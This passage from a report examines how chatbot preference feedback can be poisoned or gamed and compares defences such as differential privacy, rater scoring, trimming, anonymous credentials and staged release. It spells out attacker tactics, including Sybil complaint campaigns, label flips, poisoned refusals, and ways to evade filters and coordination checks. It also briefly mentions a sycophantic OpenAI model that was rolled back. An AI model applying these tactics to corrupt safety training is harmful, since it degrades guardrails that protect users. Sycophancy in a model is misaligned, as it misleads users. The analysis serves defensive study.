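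Questions with more possible answers are easier to manipulate. With $d$ options, attackers can skew the overall distribution of answers by about $m\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$. On a report form with 100 complaint categories, the $\sqrt d$ factor makes this error ten times larger. The error also depends on the method. The simplest extension of randomised response sends a separate noisy bit for each category and lets attackers cause an error of about $md/(\varepsilon n)$, which is another ten times larger with 100 categories.

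Cheu and colleagues suggest verifying that users' devices run the genuine randomising software, or using cryptography to combine the answers before the company sees them. The cryptographic method gives results close to those of the central version without requiring users to trust one collector.

For chatbot feedback as companies now collect it, the theorem mainly shows the risk of a possible fix. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive the rated conversation, so adding noise to Maria's click would not hide the potassium level in her message. A company could use a local method for a survey question or a bare count of complaints, but it would then have to account for the extra manipulation.

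### Central privacy limits a few poisoned records

In the central version of the survey, the company counts the true answers and adds noise once. Changing one person's answer changes the count by at most one, so even at an epsilon of 0.1 the noise is typically about 14 votes, or 0.14 points. The attackers shift the result by 0.7 points, the same as in a count without noise.

For a trained model, central privacy can also limit what attackers achieve. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) show this in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* by treating a poisoned record as a changed record. If changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, changing $k$ records can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Their theorem covers any measure of how far the model is from the attacker's goal. If that measure can't be negative, $k$ poisoned records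 can't reduce its average below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value.

Suppose that training on clean feedback would produce a model that calls a potassium level of 5.9 harmless in one run out of 1,000. The table gives the tighter of the two limits on how high an attacker could raise that probability.

| Poisoned records | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
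| 5 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.27% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 70 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The protection is strong against one or two dishonest users but disappears quickly as their number grows. Keeping the risk below 1% against 200 malicious ratings, the number in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, would require an epsilon of about 0.01. Training would then need so much noise that the model might learn little from honest users either.

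These figures are upper limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private training and succeeded once they had poisoned enough records, but the training resisted better than the theorem guarantees.

The theorem's limit holds even against an attacker who knows the whole dataset and the training method, but not the random noise. Real attackers know much less. The demanding assumption is that the developer trains the model with differential privacy. The sampling, filtering and weighting that Meta's teams described do not satisfy that definition by themselves. The limit also weakens as the attacker controls more records, and someone with 50 Sybil accounts can contribute at least 50. Under the looser definition with a $\delta$, the limit is weaker still, and an attacker with enough records might succeed every time.

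### The cost of private preference data

A reward model has to learn many quantities at once, which makes privacy more expensive than in a one-question survey. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, calculated the cost for a simplified reward model that scores an answer as a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With $n$ comparisons, the ordinary error in the weights is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Local privacy adds an error of about

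$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

which is 9.5 times the ordinary error at an epsilon of 0.1 and 0.6 times at 1. The extra error from central privacy shrinks in proportion to $n$, faster than the ordinary error does, so in a large dataset it becomes negligible.

These results assume that people choose between answers according to the reward-model formula given earlier, an assumption developers also commonly make. They also assume that the score is linear, which is less realistic. Developers can get a linear score by freezing a language model and training only its last layer, but preference tuning usually changes much more of the model.

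The most serious mismatch is that Chowdhury and colleagues protect only the choice between two answers and treat the prompt as public. That suits paid annotators who compare answers to stock questions. It would hide which answer Maria preferred but would not protect her prompt, which reveals her transplant.

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a central method that protects the prompt and the answers as well as the choice, without assuming a linear score. The method picks a model at random from all the candidates, with better-fitting ones more likely to be chosen. This would take far too much computation for a large language model, so the result is a benchmark for what might be possible.

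*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a more practical method. It applies differential privacy only to the reward model, then uses that model to choose among answers from an unchanged chatbot. In a test with Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, this worked better than earlier private methods at every privacy level tried. It also avoids adding noise to the chatbot's own training, which can leave the chatbot worse than before.

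### Why the order of noise and manipulation matters

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares two ways that private preference data can become partly false. Dishonest people may choose the wrong answer before their devices add noise, or an attacker may change the choices after the noise is added. The same distinction applied in the survey, where attackers who only lied shifted the result by 0.7 points and those who controlled their messages shifted it by up to 10.2.

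Let $\alpha$ be the share of false choices and $c(\varepsilon) = 1/(2p-1)$ the correction factor from the survey. If the ratings cover every relevant kind of answer well, lies told before the noise is added leave an error proportional to $\alpha$, and changes made afterwards leave an error proportional to $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$. Collecting more ratings does not remove either error.

Without such good coverage, the first guarantees were much weaker. Later work has improved them, most recently *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025). The table shows the part of each bound that comes from manipulation, leaving out constants, when 1% of choices are false and epsilon is 0.1.

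| Source | False choices before the noise | False choices after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ = 0.10 | $c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\alpha}$ = 2.0 |
| *SquareχPO* | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ = 0.10 | $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)\alpha}$ = 0.45 |
| Weng and colleagues | $\alpha$ = 0.01 | $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$ = 0.20 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Zhou, Wu and Orabona allow an attacker who inspects the data and picks which choices to falsify, while the other two papers assume that each choice is equally likely to be false. Still, all three bounds are worse when manipulation comes after the noise. Weng and colleagues argue from known limits on a simpler estimation problem that the remaining factor of $c(\varepsilon)$ is unavoidable.

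Weng and colleagues also showed that the standard formula for training on noisy choices is close to optimal. Chowdhury and colleagues had earlier designed a special formula because they could prove good results for the standard one only when privacy was weak.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona tested whether it matters if feedback is corrupted before or after noise is added. They used GPT2-large, a small model from 2019, and 1,697 artificial comparisons between cautious and risky financial advice. They corrupted 10% of the choices and had another model judge how often the tuned model beat its starting point. At an epsilon of 0.5, it won 64.4% of the time when the corruption came before the noise and 58.6% when it came after. At an epsilon of 1, the figures were 69.6% and 65.4%, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The experiment supports the theory, but it is too small to show how much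 the order would matter for a commercial chatbot.

Two assumptions limit how far all these bounds apply to guardrails. The first is that the attacker falsifies choices but does not write the prompts, while an ordinary chatbot user can do both. The second is that quality is measured as an average over all prompts. If one question in 100,000 is about potassium after a transplant, a company's model could answer every such question wrongly, giving Maria dangerous advice, and still meet the guarantee because its average would barely change.

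### When raters vote strategically

Some people who give misleading feedback only want the chatbot to suit them better. Suppose three users want a guardrail's strictness set to 3, 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average, 5. The user who wants 3 can report 0 instead, which lowers the average to 4. If the developer used the median, the false report would change nothing, because the middle value would still be 5.

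A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when a voting rule without randomness can produce three or more outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, the rule is either open to manipulation by misreporting or a dictatorship. Choosing the median is strategy-proof without giving one voter control if preferences are restricted so that each person has one ideal point and likes results less the further they are from it.

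Preference tuning resembles a voting rule that is easy to manipulate. When a reward model pools choices from people with different views, it implicitly uses something like the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats annotators and users as voters with reasons to misreport their preferences, and feedback design as partly a choice of voting rule.

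Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how much damage dishonest feedback can do. One of their examples, put here in terms of guardrails, has two raters and two answers. Answer A scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for caution, while answer B scores 0.75 and 0. One rater cares only about helpfulness and the other only about caution. If both are honest, A wins with a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. But if the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes helpfulness, she cancels out the other rater's preference and B wins. Her benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

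With more extreme preferences, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Fully strategy-proof methods can also perform poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater, whom all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be bad. Raters who broadly agree would lose much less.

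They also propose a compromise. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Lying can still pay slightly, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater judges more examples. Leaving out constants, the benefit lost compared with the ideal is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $n$ is now the number of comparisons per rater. With 100 raters and 10 features, the part that depends on $n$ falls to 0.1 only when each rater has judged ten million pairs. This is an upper bound, so the method may need far fewer, but a user who clicks thumbs-down twice a year provides almost nothing to work with.

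Public feedback differs from the setting of the theorem in other ways:

- The raters judge examples that someone else has selected. Chatbot users write their own prompts.
- The developer has to keep each rater's choices together. Detaching feedback from accounts, which protects Maria's privacy, would make this impossible.
- Each rater acts alone. Someone with many Sybil accounts would count many times towards the median.
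- The developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently, for example by making them more helpful without making them less cautious. Guardrails often involve a trade-off between the two.
- The raters represent everyone whose preferences matter. Users who choose to rate answers may not.

The conditions fit a company's paid annotators better than its users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on incentives for honest ratings has usually assumed contracted professionals, and proposes a way to filter and weight ratings from unvetted users instead.

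In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules that are exactly strategy-proof. They too assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features, but they do not address how to estimate those preferences from noisy ratings. One rule holds a separate vote on each question the model will face. Exaggerating does not help, because each person's view counts only as a vote for one of two answers. But a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a great deal at stake, such as transplant patients. Another rule follows one rater picked at random, which gives everyone a reason to be honest but may ignore almost everyone's wishes.

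No manipulation-resistant feedback rule protects a guardrail from people who sincerely want harmful answers, since they can get their way by rating honestly. A developer has to decide separately which preferences should count.

All of this theory also assumes that raters have settled preferences to report or conceal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often do not, particularly on questions of value, and may make up an answer on the spot. In two sets of human ratings, they found that the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so they would not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, even though nobody had tried to manipulate the result.

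## Tests of protective measures

A company has to examine each account's activity over time to catch dishonest raters, but it should discard the record of which ratings came from the same account to protect honest raters' privacy. Many of the protective measures that researchers have proposed face this conflict.

### 200 accounts before and after de-linking

Suppose one person controls 200 accounts and wants a chatbot to refuse less often when people ask about five dangerous drugs. Each account asks about all five and gives every refusal a thumbs-down, for a total of 1,000 complaints in a month.

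While complaints are still linked to accounts, it is easy to spot many accounts complaining about the same set of subjects. If two users each complained about five subjects picked at random from 1,000, the chance of both picking the same five would be about one in eight trillion. Real complaints cluster around popular subjects, but 200 accounts with identical lists would still stand out.

Then the company removes the link between complaints and accounts. It now has 200 complaints about each drug, which could come from 1,000 people, 200 people or one. A news story that sent hundreds of worried parents to the chatbot might produce much the same record. The company could still search for repeated wording, but the attacker could use a language model to rephrase each message.

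Linking complaints from the same person is useful against the attacker because it shows them together, but this also makes it dangerous for Maria. One of her complaints might mention a transplant, another a pupil's asthma and a third the collapsed footbridge. Someone who saw all three could probably identify her, even if no single complaint was enough.

X, formerly Twitter, relies on linking in Community Notes, where users rate notes that add context to posts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) analyses how coordinated accounts could manipulate the ratings. It finds that the safeguard best suited to this attack is checking for accounts that rate the same notes in similar ways, because a group becomes easier to spot each time it votes together. The attacker's main cost is maintaining the accounts, so using a new set for every target would be expensive. De-linking would make this check impossible.

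A company could compromise by keeping the links for 30 days, checking for coordination, giving each rating a weight, and then deleting the links. This would give a curious employee less time to piece together Maria's complaints. But an attacker could spread the five complaints over five months, and a company that discovered the attack after deleting the links could not find the rest of the attacker's ratings.

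### Removing data from a trained model

By the time the company discovers the attack, it may have trained a model on the complaints. Deleting the stored complaints would not change the model, and neither would erasing Maria's message if she asked the company to do so.

The surest remedy is to retrain an earlier version of the model without the unwanted records. The company has to know which records to leave out, so de-linking makes it harder to remove either an attacker's complaints or Maria's.

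In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to retrain with less computation. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. With 100 equal parts, removing Maria's message means repeating about 1% of the training. Removing the attacker's 200 accounts would mean repeating about 87% of it, because accounts assigned at random would end up in about 87 of the parts. The method suits a safety classifier better than a chatbot because a developer can average danger scores from 100 models but can't average written replies.

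Other methods adjust the finished model to behave as if it had never seen the data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they failed to remove the effects of poisoned data. It is therefore much better to catch bad feedback before training.

### Scoring the people who rate

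*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of protective measures, run at Meta. The researchers simulated users, half of them trolls, who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a small safety classifier on the labels.

The paper's most successful defence trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. It discarded everything from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, as well as any other individual labels that didn't match the predictions. The table shows how often the finished classifier was wrong.

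| What the trolls did | No defence | Checking labels only | Checking users and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Called everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Sent only harmful messages that were hard to recognise, and called them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Considering users as well as labels helped a lot against the first two kinds of troll. Against the third kind, both defences made the classifier perform worse than it did with no defence. This is worrying for guardrails because these trolls resemble someone who asks for harmful help in innocent-looking language and complains about every refusal. Ju and colleagues suggest that the defences failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

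Honest users also lost some of their influence. When trolls reversed labels, the best defence was right about only 54% of the examples it removed. Such a system could easily discard complaints from someone like Maria, who asks unusual questions.

The simulated trolls did not know about the defence or adapt to it. The researchers also tried a similar method on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot. Here too, considering a user's other messages made it easier to find bad ones, but this test did not involve ratings.

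*Users as Annotators* describes a way to score how carefully users choose between answers, even when nobody else has asked the same questions. The company shows each user pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weaker one. Careful users should pick the strong model's answer more often than careless users, who pick it about half the time. In a simulation with 400 users and 50 choices each, training on the most attentive 80% raised the tuned model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points.

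The simulation included careless users but no malicious ones. The method's scale runs from 0 for a user who chooses at random to 1 for one who is fully attentive. If careful users prefer the strong model 74% of the time, an attacker who chose honestly in 45 comparisons and picked the weaker model's answer in another five would still score about 0.7. The method also needs a history for each user, so it would not work on ratings that had been de-linked from users.

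Newer methods combine scoring with training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses annotators' disagreements about the same answers to estimate how reliable they are, then gives reliable judgements more weight. This suits paid annotators better than chatbot users, who rarely judge the same answer. *RE-PO* (2025) proves that its estimates approach each annotator's true reliability, but the proof assumes a model that already predicts people's true preferences perfectly.

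A test on a medical model shows that a defence against fake participants can backfire when the attacker knows how it works. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), participants trained a shared model by sending updates to it without sharing their patients' records. A defence called FoolsGold gave less weight to participants whose updates resembled one another. It completely blocked identical fake participants, even when they made up 60% of the total. But an attacker who knew about FoolsGold could vary the fakes enough to make them look independent, and the defence then reduced the weight of the honest participants instead. A similar defence for user feedback might also give less weight to honest people who share a complaint about a guardrail.

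### Training that tolerates wrong labels

A developer can also accept that some labels are wrong and correct for them during training, which does not require knowing who submitted what. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference has the same chance $f$ of being reversed. If $L$ is the usual DPO loss for a comparison as labelled and $L'$ is the loss with the two answers swapped, their method minimises

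$$\frac{(1-f)L-fL'}{1-2f}.$$

Suppose $f$ is 30% and a comparison has a loss of 0.31 when labelled correctly and 1.31 when reversed. The formula changes these losses to −0.44 and 2.06. Because 70% of the labels are correct, the average loss is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the same as with perfect labels.

Dividing by $1-2f$ multiplies everything by 2.5 here. Like the correction for randomised response, this can magnify lies that all push in the same direction.

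*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tested a label-flip attack by reversing 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. It also tested a defence called trimming, which removes the comparisons that would affect training most if reversed, without identifying which labels are false. The table shows how much each model differed from one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference.

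| Training method | Random reversals | Reversals of the most influential comparisons | Reversals chosen to reach a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction worked best against random errors but made the targeted attack almost four times as damaging. Trimming alone also failed against the targeted attack, because it removed only 42% of the reversed comparisons. The penalty helped, but it produced a difference of 0.069 even without an attack.

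None of these attacks was designed with the defence in mind. But the paper proves a limit on the damage that applies even if the attacker knows how trimming works, provided the developer removes at least as many comparisons as the attacker reversed. The proof covers a simple model that adjusts the weights of fixed features, and the experiment used such a model with only 384 features, so neither shows how well trimming would protect a commercial chatbot.

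*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a more flexible correction that lets the chance of a wrong label vary between examples. This should suit feedback better, since people make more mistakes on difficult questions. But it still treats wrong labels as errors that follow a pattern, which an attacker may deliberately avoid.

If a company updates its model every few hours, attackers can watch what works and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated limits on the damage an attacker can do by observing every training step and choosing each false example accordingly. They did this for estimating an average and for simple classifiers, but left more complicated models to later work.

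### Looking for poisoned data

Instead of reducing the effect of bad feedback, a developer can try to find it. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the published version of the study described above, tested several filters on data in which they had corrupted 5% of the comparisons:

- One method looks for examples that stand apart in the model's internal representation of the text. In image classifiers, poisoned examples often do, but here they did not separate clearly from clean ones.
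- Another groups examples by how they would change the model. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned examples had between one and five members, so removing them would have achieved little.
- Removing the 10% of examples that the model found hardest to fit missed most of the poison.
- Removing the examples that were easiest to fit caught 60% of the poison when the attacker had used the model's own scores to choose it, but missed most of the other kinds.

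The attackers had not designed their examples to get past these filters, so an attacker who knew about the filters could presumably do at least as well.

Poisoned refusals can be especially hard to find. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studies an attack that teaches a model to refuse questions about chosen subjects. Removing the half of the training data that was hardest to fit eliminated only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as much as removing half at random. The paper suggests that the poisoned examples did not look unusual because the model had already learned how to refuse.

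A filter can also catch nearly all poisoned examples and still be impractical because it flags too many clean ones. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) used a language model to look for contradictions in worked solutions. The model flagged 98.6% of the poisoned examples but also 43.9% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 1,000 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, it would flag about 44,000, and only about 2% of those would be poisoned.

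*SAFER* lists several other recent filters for preference data, some of which combine judgements from multiple models. Its own method identifies safety-related features inside a reward model, so that developers can find the comparisons that affect those features most.

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defence against their attack, in which the attacker is an ordinary user. Their malicious prompts were quite unlike normal questions, so a prompt filter would probably have caught many of them. An attacker who knew this could try to make the prompts look more natural.

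### Limiting what one account can do

Differential privacy can protect a user's whole history instead of each message separately. If epsilon is 1 for each message and a user sends twelve, the guarantee allows her messages together to make a result up to $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, times as likely as it would be without them. If epsilon is 1 for each user, the limit is about 2.7 times, however much she writes. The developer achieves this by limiting each account's total effect and adding enough noise to hide it. This takes more noise than protecting single messages, so the developer learns less.

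Protection for each user also limits manipulation. The same guaranteed limit on influence applies whether someone submits one rating or 200 from an account, even if they know the method. But 200 accounts count as 200 users, so the limit on their combined effect is as weak as the earlier limit for 200 separate records. The company also has to know which messages came from the same account until it has applied the limit.

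A simple cap, such as one complaint per account on each subject, has the same gap. It would stop one account from sending 1,000 complaints, but it would remove none of the complaints in the example above, because each account complains only once about each drug.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* tested a cap on the size of each participant's update, set at the median size. The cap neutralised oversized updates from fake participants until the fakes outnumbered the honest participants. The median size then came from a fake participant's update, and the model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.44, where random guessing scores 0.5. A fixed cap would have avoided this failure, but the developer would have had to know the right size in advance.

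### Processing feedback on the user's device

*Learning with Privacy at Scale* (Apple, 2017) describes a system for learning about users as a group, such as which emoji are popular. A phone adds random noise to its records, waits, and sends a random sample of them without a device identifier. Apple's servers discard the sender's internet address and combine the reports.

In 2025 Apple described a version for longer texts. Apple writes artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to phones whose owners have agreed to take part. Each phone checks which summary is closest to its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy answer. Apple learns which artificial emails are realistic without receiving any real ones.

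A chatbot company could use artificial complaints in the same way. Maria's phone might report that her complaint was closest to the artificial complaint "The chatbot refused to explain a blood test", without sending her potassium level or the details of her transplant. This would help most when the chatbot runs on the phone. If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company already has her question, though its reviewers and training systems might not need it.

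Cheu and colleagues proved that the noise makes false reports more powerful. In the earlier survey of 10,000 users, if the attacker's 200 accounts always sent "yes", they would shift a plain count by 1.4 points, but with an epsilon of 1 they would shift the corrected result by 2.6. Apple has used an epsilon of 4 for emoji, with one report a day. For a yes-or-no question, that setting would hardly magnify the attack, but one report could multiply an observer's odds about the true answer by 55.

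### How anonymous voting credentials work

Cryptography offers a way to limit how often people vote without recording who they are. Privacy Pass, which Davidson and colleagues described in 2018, lets people prove that they have already passed a test for humans without websites being able to follow them around. A similar system for ratings could work like this:

1. Maria proves to an issuer, such as a government office or a bank, that she is a real person who has not yet collected this month's votes.
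2. Her phone creates ten random numbers, disguises them, and sends the disguised versions to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs them and records that Maria has had her ten votes.
4. Her phone removes the disguise. She now has ten signed numbers that the issuer has never seen.
5. When she rates an answer, her phone sends one signed number with the rating. The company checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

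The disguise relies on arithmetic with remainders. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Maria's phone picks 5 as its vote number and 2 as its disguise. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, which is also 7. The issuer signs this remainder by raising it to the power of its secret number, giving 7⁷, and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 28. The phone divides 28 by its disguise to get 14, which is the signature for 5.

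Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the company sees only 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they cannot match the two pairs, because a different disguise would have turned another vote number into 7 too. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits so that nobody can work out the secret number.

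*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general credential that proves someone is a real person. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the person can use it to create a different pseudonym for every service. A chatbot company would see the same pseudonym each time Maria visited, but could not link it to her pseudonyms on other services.

These two designs handle the conflict over linking ratings in different ways. With single-use votes, the company cannot tell whether two ratings came from the same person, so it cannot score raters or notice that the same group keeps voting together. With a lasting pseudonym, it can do both, but it can also collect Maria's complaints under one label. A pseudonym that changed every month would give the company some of each rater's history while limiting how much it could piece together about them.

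Neither design can verify that the person voting is the one who received the credential. To submit 1,000 complaints at ten votes per person, an attacker would need credentials from 100 people, which would cost $2,000 if each sold a month's votes for $20. At that price, the 25,000 malicious conversations in the earlier large-company example would cost $50,000, which might deter a prankster but not a government. The attacker could also borrow votes from relatives, pressure employees or steal phones. Frequent identity checks would make this harder but also burden honest users.

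Someone might also collect credentials from more than one issuer, while people without identity documents might get none. Maria's signed number doesn't hide her words, so the company would still have to remove identifying details, which masking does poorly. And if she rates an answer while signed in to her account, the company can record who she is. To avoid this, it would need to receive ratings through a separate channel that isn't linked to her account.

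The mathematics behind such credentials is well understood, and Privacy Pass is widely used to block bots. The limit on votes also holds against an attacker who knows how the system works. But the use of Privacy Pass against bots provides little evidence about how many people would sell their votes on a chatbot's answers.

### Using feedback without training on it directly

A company can avoid much of the risk by treating complaints as reasons to investigate. In the drug example, staff could read 50 complaints about each drug, conclude that the refusals were right, and change nothing. The attacker would have wasted some staff time but supplied no training labels. If the staff found a real mistake, they could write their own examples of it, so no user's message would enter the training data.

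This requires people to read some private conversations, but far fewer than a system that trains on all of them would collect. It also works without the senders' identities, so the company can detach complaints from accounts first. The remaining danger is that 200 false complaints push 20 honest ones down the list, though the random checks of blocked requests described above would help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* similarly argues that platforms should defend against manipulation by changing how they collect feedback as well as how they combine it.

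Before release, the company can put the same safety questions to the old and new models. Attackers cannot change the results by voting, as they could in an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings. But the questions have to cover the subject under attack. If the attack affects one subject in 1,000 and the test covers 300 chosen at random, the test has a 70% chance of missing the attack. An attacker who knew the questions could choose another subject, so the company should keep some of them secret.

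Releasing a model to a few users first gives the company another chance to notice problems. Suppose the new model handles 100,000 conversations during this stage, and one conversation in 100,000 concerns potassium after a transplant. The chance that the subject never comes up is 37%. If it does come up, Maria may be the only person who sees the dangerous answer, and she may not realise it is wrong.

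Staged release works better against broad changes than against narrow ones. One broad change was the sycophancy that led OpenAI to restore its previous model and promise more testing. Restoring an old model does not remove the harmful ratings from the feedback data, so the problem may return if the company trains the next version on them. Removing those ratings is much easier if the company can still tell which accounts they came from.

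### The measures compared

| Measure | Effect on privacy | Effect on manipulation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking ratings to find coordinated accounts | Harmful: exposes a user's history | Good against accounts that act alike | Moderate; a similar check failed against an informed attacker |
| Scoring raters by reliability | Harmful: needs a history for each user | Helps against careless users and simple trolls, and can backfire against subtle ones | Moderate for simulations; no informed attacker |
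| Correcting for random wrong labels | None | Helps with honest mistakes but can magnify targeted attacks | Moderate; small models |
| Trimming influential comparisons | None | Depends on the attack | Proof covers informed attackers, but only for simple models |
| Searching for poisoned data | Small: may require closer inspection | Often misses the poison or flags too much clean data | Fairly strong evidence of weakness, even against uninformed attackers |
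| Differential privacy for each user | Strong protection in published results and models | Limits one account, but not hundreds | Strong proof, including informed attackers; costly in practice |
| Caps on each account | Requires short-term linking | Stops one busy account, but not many quiet ones | Limited testing |
| Noise added on the user's device | Strong if the text stays there | Can magnify false reports | Strong: Apple uses it, and a proof shows the weakness |
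| Anonymous credentials | Hide who voted, but not what they wrote | Make extra votes costly; people can still sell or lend them | Strong for the cryptography, weak for chatbot ratings |
| Using complaints only to find problems | Staff read some conversations, but training needs none | Attackers can distract staff but cannot supply labels | Mostly reasoning |
| Fixed tests, staged release and rollback | Little effect | Catch broad changes better than rare ones | Moderate; company records, but no known poisoning case |
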